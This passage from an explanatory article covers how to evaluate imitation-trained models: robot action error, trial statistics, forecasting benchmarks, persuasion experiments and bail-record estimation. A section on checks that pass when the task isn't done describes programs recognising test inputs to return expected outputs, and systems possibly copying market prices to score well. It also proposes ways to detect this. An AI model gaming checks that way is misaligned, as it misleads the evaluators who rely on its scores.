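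| What differed between the models | Models | Plain error: correlation with success | Plain error: regret (points) | Critical moments: correlation with success | Critical moments: regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 5 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning method | 6 | −0.77 | 1.3 | −0.94 | 0 |
| Size of the part that produces actions | 5 | −0.70 | 2.9 | −0.70 | 0 |
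| Architecture | 3 | −0.50 | 25.8 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Underlying vision-language model | 4 | −0.40 | 0.8 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | 9.2 | −0.70 | 0 |
| All models together | 27 | −0.61 | 42.5 | −0.87 | 0 |

Plain action error ranked the models perfectly when only the length of training differed, but in almost reverse order when only the amount of data did. Each single-factor row has at most six models, so the exact correlations mean little, but other studies agree with both results.

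*Train Offline, Test Online* (Zhou, Dean and colleagues, 2023) tested four checkpoints, or versions of a model saved at different points in training, on a real robot arm. The robot did better as the error fell, then worse at the last checkpoint, where overtraining had raised the error again. In Park and Levine's simulations, however, performance kept improving after the action error had stopped falling.

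Kripner and Straka compared models trained on between 100 and 10,000 demonstrations for the same number of updates. All of them had an action error between 22 and 24 millimetres, but their success rates after a final phase of training ranged from 8% to 48%. In Cowling's experiments, however, increasing the number of demonstrations from 12 to 200 lowered the error by 31% to 40%. This may be because the small datasets left large parts of the board uncovered. The typical held-out ball was 19 millimetres from the nearest ball in the training data with 12 demonstrations, and 5 millimetres with 200. But Kripner and Straka's smallest dataset was also small, so this can't be the whole explanation.

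### The arm that never starts

In many of the failures Cowling recorded, the arm never moved. This happened in 96% of rollouts for Diffusion Policy in its original form and 47% for SmolVLA, but never for ACT or π0.5. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved.

A model that never starts even matches the first frames of every demonstration perfectly, because each recording began with a short pause before the demonstrator touched the controls. Cowling compares such a model with driving models that stop and fail to set off again, because in their training data a stationary car usually stays stationary.

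Cutting the pauses out of the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70. Its held-out scores got slightly worse, but they aren't strictly comparable because the pauses were also cut from the held-out recordings. Part of the problem was that the tests took place in a dimmer room than the demonstrations. In brighter light, the original models started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2 of 50. Held-out recordings made under the same conditions as the training data can't reveal this kind of weakness.

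Action error was informative once the arm started. For SmolVLA, it had a correlation of −0.81 with success among the rollouts that started, but only −0.18 with whether the arm started at all. SmolVLA and π0.5 are the only two families that Cowling scored over the same number of steps. With 200 demonstrations, their action errors were nearly equal, and so were their success rates in rollouts that started (71% and 73%). Over all rollouts, SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 73%, almost entirely because SmolVLA often failed to start.

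The evidence against action error is therefore narrower than the reversed ranking suggests. In this study, action error measured fairly well how skilfully a robot carried out the task from states like the demonstrator's, but it couldn't show whether the robot would reach those states. These results come from one task on one arm in one laboratory, and another task may have other failures that never appear in demonstrations. Cowling proposes checking for the failure to start by showing a model the opening frames of held-out demonstrations and measuring whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second, but nobody has yet tested whether this check predicts which arms start.

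### Counting only the moments that matter

Plain action error gives every moment of a demonstration the same weight. Huang and colleagues describe a gripper that moves a bottle. It has to line up precisely with the mouth of the bottle to grasp it, but can then carry it high or low. The carrying takes longer and varies more between attempts, so it dominates the average error even though it hardly affects whether the robot succeeds.

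Their alternative measures error only in critical intervals, the short stretches where precision decides the outcome. A vision-language model marks these stretches in each held-out demonstration using three general criteria: purposeful contact with an object, precise movement near a target, and visibly difficult or risky handling. The method then processes the predicted actions as the robot would when running, for example by averaging overlapping predictions, and allows for small differences in timing.

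Choosing which moments to score matters most. Restricting the plain error to critical intervals, with no other change, strengthened the correlation across all 27 models from −0.61 to −0.78 and reduced the regret from 42.5 to 25.8 points. The full method reached −0.87 and picked the best model. The correlation held up when the researchers shifted the intervals by up to 40% of their length, so the marking doesn't need to be exact.

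The results were less consistent on a real robot arm. Huang and colleagues compared models on four tasks, once with new objects and once in new surroundings, for eight comparisons in all. The model with the lowest critical-interval error performed best in four of them, and the model with the lowest plain error did so in two. Both measures were less reliable on two of the tasks, where different people had recorded the training and held-out demonstrations. When the task was to unplug something in new surroundings, models with higher error on either measure performed better. Some of the measured error was probably a difference in style between the people.

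Critical-interval error doesn't penalize harmless differences in the unimportant parts of a task, but it still measures error against the demonstrator's way of grasping the bottle, so a robot that found a better grip would score worse. This is a serious limit when the goal is to surpass the demonstrator. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can misjudge a model that succeeds by a method absent from the demonstrations.

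### What the score is good for

A very low score is strong evidence that training has failed. If every question has one right answer, a model whose agreement with the demonstrator is below 2*q* − 1 must be worse than the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is right 80% of the time (*q* = 0.8), this threshold is 60%. To be as good as the demonstrator, the model must make up for each question that only the demonstrator gets right with one that only the model gets right. The demonstrator is wrong on only 20% of questions, so the model can disagree on at most 40% and still be as good. The rule fails when questions have many right answers.

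Evaluators rarely know *q* exactly, but they can still look for outliers. Cowling notes that broken runs, faulty training settings and wrong lists of demonstrations show up as scores that don't fit with the rest. Zhou and colleagues, who let outside researchers submit models to a shared robot, suggest using action error as a sanity check before submission. A robot can still fail despite a good score, as with the arms that never started.

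Agreement can also be suspiciously high, because a model that rarely disagrees with the demonstrator can't be much better. If a developer claims that a model with 98% agreement is far better than the demonstrator, either the claim is wrong or the test set leaves out the questions on which the model is better.

Comparing checkpoints from a single training run is safer than comparing different models, because the data, the architecture and the number of steps predicted stay the same. In Cowling's runs, ACT's action error on held-out demonstrations stopped falling after 20% to 40% of training, and only Diffusion Policy with at least 100 demonstrations was still improving at the end. But Cowling ran only final checkpoints on the arm, so the study doesn't show whether success levelled off at the same time.

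The learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model, can distort such comparisons. Kripner and Straka took a checkpoint that succeeded in 29% of trials and trained it a little longer while reducing the learning rate to zero. Its success rate rose to 60%. They conclude that developers should do this to every checkpoint before comparing them. Averaging the model's weights over the same updates worked nearly as well in a first test.

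When a model is meant to surpass its demonstrator, even comparing checkpoints from the same run by their agreement with the demonstrator becomes less reliable late in training. Early on, a model that agrees more often is usually learning the task. Once it can do most of what the demonstrator can, further gains in agreement may come from copying the demonstrator's mistakes, which raises the score just as learning the task does.

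Disagreements are also useful as a list of cases for people to review, since they account for the whole difference in value between the model and the demonstrator. On 1,000 questions, the model that is right 90% of the time with independent mistakes agrees with the demonstrator on 740. Of the other 260, the model is right on 180 and the demonstrator on 80, and this difference of 100 questions is the model's 10-point lead.

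Reviewers don't have to judge all 260 disagreements. In a random sample of 100, they should find the model right in about 69 and the demonstrator right in about 31. Multiplying the difference, 38%, by the 26% of questions in dispute gives an estimate of 10 points for the model's lead in accuracy. The same method can compare two imitators if reviewers judge questions on which the imitators' answers differ. The reviewers must be able to tell which answer is right, so they need more time, skill or information than the demonstrator had.

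Reviewing only the disagreements measures the model's lead over the demonstrator but not how often the model is right, because nobody reviews the mistakes the two share. If their mistakes are independent, only 20 of the 740 agreed answers are wrong. A model that has copied half of the demonstrator's mistakes and makes no others has the same 10-point lead, but 100 of its 900 agreed answers are wrong. To find shared mistakes, reviewers also have to check a sample of the agreed answers.

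## Running the model and measuring outcomes

An evaluator who can run the model can give it and the demonstrator the same tasks and compare the results. A won game, an assembled part or a correct forecast counts the same however the model achieved it. Chess ratings from games against a standard opponent are one example. Luck affects every run, so the reliability of the comparison depends on the design of the trial.

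### Setting up the trial

The evaluator first needs an outcome that the demonstrator was also pursuing. Before the first run, the evaluator should write down what counts as a success, the time limit, the number of runs and how to handle a run that someone has to stop. Otherwise the evaluator can easily choose rules afterwards that flatter the model. If the model is exactly as good as the demonstrator and the evaluator tests ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of wrongly showing the model to be better, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about 40%. Stopping the trial as soon as the model is ahead also makes a false alarm more likely.

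The model and the demonstrator should be tested on the same cases, none of them from the training data. For a robot, this means returning the objects to the same marked positions before each trial. The order of their trials should be random, so that a change in the lighting or a loosening gripper doesn't affect only one of them.

The person scoring the results shouldn't know whether the model or a demonstrator produced them. A scorer who expects the model to win may judge it more leniently, for example by counting a plate that leans in the rack as correctly placed.

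Evaluators should also report failures by type. If all 20 of the demonstrator's failures were misplaced plates, but three of the model's 12 failures were broken plates, the model may be the worse choice despite its higher success rate.

### How many trials

Suppose the model succeeds in 88 of 100 runs and the demonstrator in 80 of 100. The difference is 8 points, and its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is

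√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.052

or about 5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −2 to +18 points. The model could be far better than the demonstrator or slightly worse. Researchers call a difference statistically significant if this interval excludes zero, so this one isn't.

To plan a trial, the evaluator picks the smallest difference worth detecting and the power, which is the chance that the trial will find a difference of that size significant. For 80% power, each side needs about

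*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². If the true rates are 88% and 80%, that is about 325 runs for each side. If they are 84% and 80%, it is more than 1,400. With ten runs a side, the number Cowling used for most robot models, a trial can reliably detect only gaps of more than 50 points.

These figures assume that the two sides face separate cases. If both attempt the same 100 cases, the results might look like this:

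| | Demonstrator succeeds | Demonstrator fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model succeeds | 78 | 10 |
| Model fails | 2 | 10 |

The totals are still 88 and 80, but the difference comes only from the 12 cases where one side succeeded and the other failed. The standard error of the difference is now √[(0.12 − 0.08²) / 100], or 3.4 points, and the interval runs from about +1 to +15. A new trial with the same proportions would need about 140 cases for 80% power.

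Pairing helps because a case that is hard for the model is usually hard for the demonstrator too. If their failures were unrelated, pairing would not reduce the number of cases needed, and distinguishing the model from the demonstrator would take about 27 cases instead of 12. Repeating the same few cases is much less useful. Ten runs on each of ten cases provide less information than one run on each of 100, because a model that fails a case once will probably fail it again.

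Some outcomes are scores rather than successes or failures. *Reliably compare algorithm performance*, a tutorial from the open-source library imitation, trains a behaviour clone of a program that balances a pole on a cart, then runs both programs ten times each. The original averages 139 points and the clone 126. The tutorial uses a permutation test to check whether luck could explain the gap. The test pools the 20 scores, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten, and counts how often the groups differ by at least as much as the original and the clone did. This happened rarely enough for the original to count as significantly better. The tutorial cautions that finding no significant difference wouldn't prove two programs equal. It adds that another training run might produce a better or worse clone, so a claim about a training method requires testing several models trained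 with it.

When an evaluator picks the best of several models by their test scores, the winner's score tends to overstate its true success rate. If ten models all have a true success rate of 80% and each is run 100 times, the highest score will typically be about 86%. The evaluator should run the winner again on new cases before comparing it with the demonstrator.

### Physical tasks

*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested robots that receive a video of a person doing a task and then have to do it with the objects in front of them. At the easiest of four levels, these are the same objects in the same places. At the hardest, the robot has to achieve the same purpose with a different kind of object, such as making a drink from matcha powder when there is no tea bag. Four models controlled a real two-armed robot on ten tasks at every level, with five runs of each task at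 each level. Fifteen models did the same in simulation, with ten runs each.

Ten volunteers from outside the project scored the runs. They watched the demonstration next to two runs by different models on the same case, without knowing which models produced them or how hard the level was. They judged whether each run succeeded, partly succeeded or failed, rated it from 0 to 10, and said which run they preferred. Only full successes counted towards the success rate.

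For the simulated runs, the researchers also wrote an automatic check for each task. In the kettle task, for example, the cup must end up with at least 20 units of liquid and the robot may spill at most 20. The automatic success rates correlated at 0.86 with the human ones on the same runs.

This is good support for using the check to compare models in simulation, but the correlation is between success rates for groups of runs, so people and the check could still disagree about many single runs. The correlation would also be the same if the check's success rate were 10 percentage points higher than people's in every group. An evaluator should therefore report how often the check passes a run that people fail, and the reverse. The human scores are also uncertain, because the paper doesn't report how well the volunteers agreed. It says that they judged each run three to five times, but 15,000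 comparisons of two runs could cover at most 30,000 of the 36,000 simulated runs.

The real-robot trials had no automatic check for success, and the simulation poorly predicted how difficulty would affect the real robot. On tasks from the training set, the real robot's average success rate fell from 54% at the third level to 39% at the hardest, while the simulated average rose from 48% to 63%. The averages cover different sets of models, so they aren't directly comparable, but Zhou and colleagues also point out that a robot in simulation could often handle the new object much as it had handled the old one.

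The recordings from the real robot also showed how runs failed, which a developer can act on more easily than a success rate. Two of the models often did the steps in the right order but closed the gripper before reaching the object, or let go too early or too late. When the task was to hang a mug on a rack, models often grasped the mug but didn't lift it high enough.

The study compares models with each other, not with people. An evaluator could include the demonstrators' runs in the same blind comparison, because they recorded the robot demonstrations by remote control on the same kind of arm.

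### Resolved forecasts

The usual score for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the average over all questions of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes.

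Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the event's true probability is *q*, the expected score for a forecast of *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

A forecaster can get a good Brier score and still be overconfident, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to events that happen 20% of the time and 95% to events that happen 80% of the time. The score is 0.18, better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, but anyone who takes precautions only against risks above 10% would wrongly ignore the first group. Evaluators should therefore also check how often events happened at each stated probability.

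The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments between AI systems and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question on a head-to-head score. The *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the teams were equally good, was 0.935. These figures imply a standard error of about 3 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 6 points in the bots' favour to 6 in the professionals'. A gap as large as the professionals' 20-point lead in the second quarter of 2025 is therefore very unlikely, though the result doesn't show that the teams are equal. In the individual ranking, four professionals still finished above every bot.

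The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench is a continuously updated test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no significant difference between superforecasters and the leading system, from the company Cassi AI (*p* = 0.41). But the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, and they and the latest models answered none of the same questions, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

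If forecasters answer different questions, raw Brier scores would favour whoever got the easier ones, so ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. Many of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the difficulty estimate for these questions is the Brier score of the market price.

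Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. The company says that the superforecasters in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but the objection is fair because matching people who work alone doesn't show that a system would match the team a client would hire. The institute plans to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

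### Effects on people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on persuasion and registered their analysis plans before collecting data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. They didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The AI systems moved participants' ratings 4.6 points further than these debaters did.

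People don't always act on the opinions they report, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Each of 2,888 participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser, or the control chatbot, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for years. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so they were pursuing the outcome the researchers measured.

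Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference is 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). Hackenburg and colleagues also describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but this ratio of the two gains is much less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' gain could plausibly range from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

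The same design would work for a model trained on the canvassers' conversations, although the canvassers weren't directly this model's demonstrators. The evaluator would also have to decide whether money raised is the only outcome that matters. In the experiments on opinions, the total number of factual claims a persuader made predicted their success better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. An evaluator who cares about honesty therefore has to score it separately.

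### Finding the decision that went wrong

A lost chess game may contain 40 good moves and one blunder, and the result doesn't show which move was the blunder. Scoring the steps of a task gives more information. The kettle task in *The Imitator Game* has four steps: reaching the handle, lifting the kettle, moving it over the cup and tilting it. The model GR00T-N1.6 succeeded in 51% of simulated runs on tasks from its training set but completed 81% of the steps. If its successful runs completed every step, its failed runs completed about 60% of them on average, so it could usually begin a task. But the steps describe one way of doing the task, and a robot that found a better way would score lower, so evaluators should use step scores to explain the final result, not to replace it.

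In a simulator or a board game, the evaluator can also return to an earlier position, change one decision and play on. Conversations don't allow this, but an evaluator can change one feature of the model and repeat the whole trial. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI systems won by supplying more information. They slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and cut its messages from about 294 words to 55. This eliminated its 4.1-point lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. They changed speed and length together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

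### Rare disasters

A model that causes a disaster once in 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of getting through a 100-run trial without one. If a disaster does as much harm as 100 ordinary failures, disasters at that rate add the equivalent of 10 points to the model's failure rate, which outweighs the 8-point lead in the earlier example. When a trial of *n* runs contains no disasters, the 95% upper confidence limit on their true rate is about 3/*n*, or 3% for 100 runs. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a disaster.

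Evaluators can learn more from a limited number of runs by deliberately testing dangerous situations. If icy roads make up 1% of driving, half the tests can take place on ice as long as those results count for only 1% of the average. Near misses, such as hard braking, are more common than crashes and may give an earlier warning. Neither method covers dangers that nobody has thought of, so developers usually also release a model gradually, with someone ready to intervene.

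### Outcomes that arrive late

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered the policy questions, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 over a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI's lead had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and those who had talked with the AI no longer differed detectably from those who had talked with a canvasser. Measurements taken right after the conversation would therefore have greatly overstated the AI's lasting advantage.

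The outcome of a forecast may not be known for years, so evaluators often use questions that resolve soon. ForecastBench ranks new systems on a preliminary leaderboard after about ten days. This leaderboard uses only questions generated from databases, such as those on share prices. In July 2026, 17 entries on it ranked above the superforecasters. On market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events, only Cassi's system and one anonymous entry did. So the early results come from the questions that suit AI best. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range ones.

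Another way to avoid the wait is to ask about events that have already happened. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* gives each question a date in the past and has the model research it in an archive. The answer can leak in through the model's training data or a document written after that date. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such tests, doesn't treat their results as proof that any system equals superforecasters. Epoch AI notes that questions about the future remove the risk of a leak from training data.

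Evaluators can use an early measure for every model and keep following at least a sample of cases to check later whether the early measure ranked the models correctly. Waiting doesn't help if a past decision prevented the outcome, as when a judge kept a defendant in jail.

### Checks that pass when the task isn't done

A model may pass an automatic check without doing the task, because the check tests only for something that normally accompanies success. For example, a program can pass its tests by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Training a model against a check makes this more likely, because training rewards anything that passes.

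ForecastBench's market questions had this kind of weakness because the test gave forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026 had scored worse than the price they received. None had beaten it by more than luck could explain, given so many comparisons. A system could therefore outscore most of these forecasters by repeating the price. *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. Any good forecaster will tend to agree with the market, but hardly that closely. Nobody has shown that the top-ranked systems copy prices, but we can't rule it out from their scores on these questions.

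The remedy is to measure how often the shortcut alone succeeds and credit the model only with its improvement over that rate. Zhou and colleagues did something similar by giving robots a video of the wrong task. One model, ACT, succeeded in 81% of simulated runs with the right video and still succeeded in 30% with a video of an unrelated task, presumably because it could identify the right task from the objects in front of the robot. The robot did complete the task in those runs, but that isn't evidence that it followed the demonstration. Another model, Diffusion Policy, dropped from 67% with the right video to zero with the wrong one.

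Evaluators should also audit a random sample of the check's verdicts. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), AI agents decided the outcomes of 1,499 forecasting questions, and an expert reviewed 100 of them. The expert found three questions that should have been thrown out, and the agents had caught one of these. Careful checking took 13 minutes per question, or about 22 hours for the sample, and would have taken more than 300 hours for the full set. If the model is trained further against the same check, evaluators need to audit a new sample, because the model may have learned to pass in ways that the old one didn't contain.

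## Estimating outcomes from records of past human decisions

A court is unlikely to let an untested model decide which defendants to release so that an evaluator can count how many reoffend. Lending, medicine and child protection have similar limits. In these fields, the evaluator often has only records of what people decided and what happened next, and has to estimate from them how well the model would have done.

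### Selective labels

A bail record shows whether a defendant reoffended or missed a court date only if a judge released them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The labels are the known outcomes, and they are selective because the demonstrators' decisions determined which cases have one.

An evaluator can use records of past decisions to check a model's decisions where it is stricter than the demonstrators, but not where it is more lenient. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), D'Amour recalls consulting for a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which was right, but there was no such record for loans that the officer had refused and the model would have approved.

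A model tested only on defendants whom judges released can do well on them and badly on everyone else, because the released defendants are the ones who looked safest to a judge. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, point out that even with unlimited records, this test measures only the error rate among released defendants.

### Importance weighting

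Importance weighting uses the cases in which the demonstrators did what the model would have done. It counts each of these cases more than once to represent the cases in which the demonstrators did something else.

Suppose demonstrators faced 1,000 comparable cases and chose option B in 200 of them, with 120 successes. An evaluator wants to estimate how often a model that always chooses B would have succeeded. The demonstrators chose B 20% of the time, so each of the 200 cases gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. The 120 successes then count as 600 out of 1,000, for an estimated success rate of 60%.

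When all the cases are alike, this is the same as the plain success rate among the 200. The weights start to matter when demonstrators choose B more often in some kinds of case than in others:

| Type of case | Cases | Demonstrators chose B | Successes with B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 500 | 150 | 105 | 3.33 |
| Complex | 500 | 50 | 15 | 10 |

The demonstrators succeeded in 120 of the 200 cases where they chose B, but this 60% rate is high because they chose B mostly for simple cases. The weighted estimate is (105 × 3.33 + 15 × 10) / 1,000, or 50%, which is the expected success rate of a model that always chooses B.

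The general formula also covers models that choose different options in different cases, or choose at random:

estimated value = (1/*n*) × the sum over all *n* cases of [π(*a* | *x*) / μ(*a* | *x*)] × *r*

Here *x* is the information recorded about the case, *a* is the demonstrator's decision and *r* is its outcome. Given *x*, the demonstrators make decision *a* with probability μ, and the model makes it with probability π. If the model would never make that decision, the case gets a weight of zero.

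Large weights make the estimate unreliable. With 200 comparable cases of option B, the standard error of the 60% estimate is about 3.5 points. If the demonstrators had chosen B only 10 times, each case would have a weight of 100 and the standard error would be over 15 points. If they had never chosen B, the records would contain no evidence about its outcomes.

Unequal weights also waste data. The loss is commonly measured by the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the simple and complex cases in the table it is 150, so the 200 recorded uses of B provide about as much information as 150 equally weighted ones.

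Nobody writes down a judge's probability of releasing a defendant, so the evaluator has to estimate it. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, estimate it by training a model to predict the human decision, which is always recorded even when the outcome isn't. Such a model is an imitator, so an imitator can be useful even when nobody wants to copy the demonstrators. However, its probabilities have to be accurate, not just its top choice.

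### Doubly robust estimation

Another approach is to train a second model on the recorded cases to predict outcomes, then use it to predict the result of every decision the evaluated model would make. This fills in the missing outcomes, but any error in the predictions affects the estimate. Doubly robust estimation combines these predictions with importance weighting. It averages the predicted outcomes, then corrects that average using the weighted prediction errors from cases where the demonstrator and the evaluated model made the same decision.

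Write *m* for the decision the evaluated model makes in a case, and *q*(*x*, *m*) for the predicted outcome of that decision. The estimate is the average over all cases of

*q*(*x*, *m*) + *I* × [*r* − *q*(*x*, *m*)] / μ(*m* | *x*)

where *I* is 1 if the demonstrator also chose *m* and 0 otherwise.

In the example with 1,000 comparable cases, suppose the outcome predictor overestimates option B's chance of success, putting it at 70% in every case. That implies 140 successes in the 200 cases where demonstrators chose B, but there were only 120, so the errors add up to −20. Multiplying by the weight of 5 gives −100, an average of −10 percentage points over the 1,000 cases. Adding this correction lowers the estimate from 70% to 60%.

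If the predicted rate of 60% is correct, the prediction errors on the 200 cases add up to zero, so even a wrong weight doesn't change the estimate. The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, the estimate is right if either the outcome predictions or the probabilities are right. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too.

Neither half of the method provides information about decisions the demonstrators never made. If they never chose B, the records contain no outcomes of B to check the predictions against, so the estimate consists entirely of uncorrected predictions about cases unlike any in the data.

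Both methods also assume that, among cases that look the same in the record, the demonstrators' choice was unrelated to how the case would turn out. Judges can easily violate this assumption by using information that isn't in the record. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper, and the judge releases the 50 whose relatives came to court to vouch for them. Five of these miss their trial. Of the other 50, 20 would have missed theirs if released. To estimate what would happen if a model released all 100, importance weighting counts each released defendant twice and predicts 10 missed trials, but the true number would be 25. A doubly robust estimate would make the same mistake, because both of its parts rely on the same incomplete record.

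### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, a method that compares a model with human judges without filling in missing outcomes. It relies on differences in the judges' leniency.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of them reoffend. The evaluator has the model rank those 900 by risk and removes the riskiest 100, as if the model had jailed them. Those 100 include 40 of the 90 who reoffended, so 800 released defendants remain, 50 of whom reoffended. The evaluator then finds a stricter judge who released 800 of 1,000 defendants. If 70 of those 800 reoffended, the model would have prevented more crime without jailing more people.

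With 1,000 cases per judge, the difference of 2 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 4 points, so the evaluator would need somewhat more cases to be confident that the difference is above zero.

The comparison also requires the two judges to have similar caseloads. If the lenient judge mostly hears minor cases, 50 failures might be a poor result. Courts that assign cases to judges at random come close to meeting this condition, and an evaluator can check whether the judges' defendants have similar ages, charges and criminal records.

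The other assumption is that the model would release only defendants whom the lenient judge released. Suppose the model instead ranks all 1,000 defendants and releases the 800 it rates safest, including 30 whom the lenient judge jailed. If the records show 46 failures among the other 770, the 30 could add anywhere from zero to 30 more, for a total between 46 and 76. The stricter judge had 70 failures, so the evaluator could no longer tell whether the model or that judge was better.

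An evaluator can avoid this assumption by testing a two-stage system, in which a lenient judge decides first and the model can then select more people to jail. But that system benefits from whatever the judge noticed, so its result doesn't show how well the model would do alone.

### The New York bail study

In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges in New York City. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, the researchers trained a standard machine learning method on released defendants to predict the risk of misconduct before trial, which they measured mainly by failure to appear in court. The study counts this as crime. Because the courts had assigned cases to judges at random, the researchers could compare stricter judges with more lenient ones.

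Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the next most dangerous people. Had they chosen by predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing 48% as many people, or a 76% larger reduction at the same jailing rate.

The researchers also simulated an algorithm that ranked all defendants by risk, including those whom even the most lenient judges had jailed. They varied their assumptions about how many of these jailed defendants would have committed a crime if released, up to the extreme case in which all of them would have. If the algorithm jailed as many people as the judges did, it would have reduced crime by between 14.4% and 24.7%. It could instead have jailed between 18.5% and 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The lower figures are more convincing because they don't depend on jailed defendants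 being as safe as their records suggested.

One of the study's models imitated the judges, learning to predict their decisions rather than the defendants' behaviour. Its decisions would still have reduced crime more than the judges' own. As with the low-temperature chess models, this is probably because it did not reproduce the judges' occasional mistakes.

The judges also shared some mistakes. They were too ready to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model trained to imitate the judges would tend to copy these mistakes, whereas a model trained on outcomes could learn to avoid them.

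### What judges know and what they want

Judges see things that aren't in the data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give expressions of remorse and gang tattoos as examples. If this information is useful, a jailed defendant is more dangerous than a released one with the same record, and an estimate that treats them alike will make a lenient model look too good.

The extra information may not improve decisions, since judges can also react to things that predict nothing. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations, and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they did so. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report from a later version of this work that some judges did better, and that these judges were less likely to release defendants whose case reports described aggravating circumstances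 or violent charges. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. The study included only 62 judges, but it suggests that unrecorded facts help some judges and mislead others.

A judge may also have goals besides preventing the outcome that the evaluator measures. For example, a judge who jails a low-risk defendant may have judged the risk correctly but want to deter others. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced it by studying bail, where the law lets judges consider far fewer factors than in sentencing. They also found that the algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities, and that the gains remained when they accounted for judges caring about a defendant's job or marriage.

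Rambachan reanalysed the same New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report his estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes improved results, but whether replacing all their decisions did so depended on the weight given to each goal.

The problem is worse when the recorded outcome covers only part of what people are trying to do. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studies a child abuse hotline whose staff decide which calls to investigate. The records show whether the authorities later removed the child from the home. But a child in danger may need help other than removal, and the investigation itself may reduce the danger. A model that predicts removals better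 than the staff do could therefore be worse at protecting children. Better statistical methods can't correct this, because the records don't contain the outcome that matters.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

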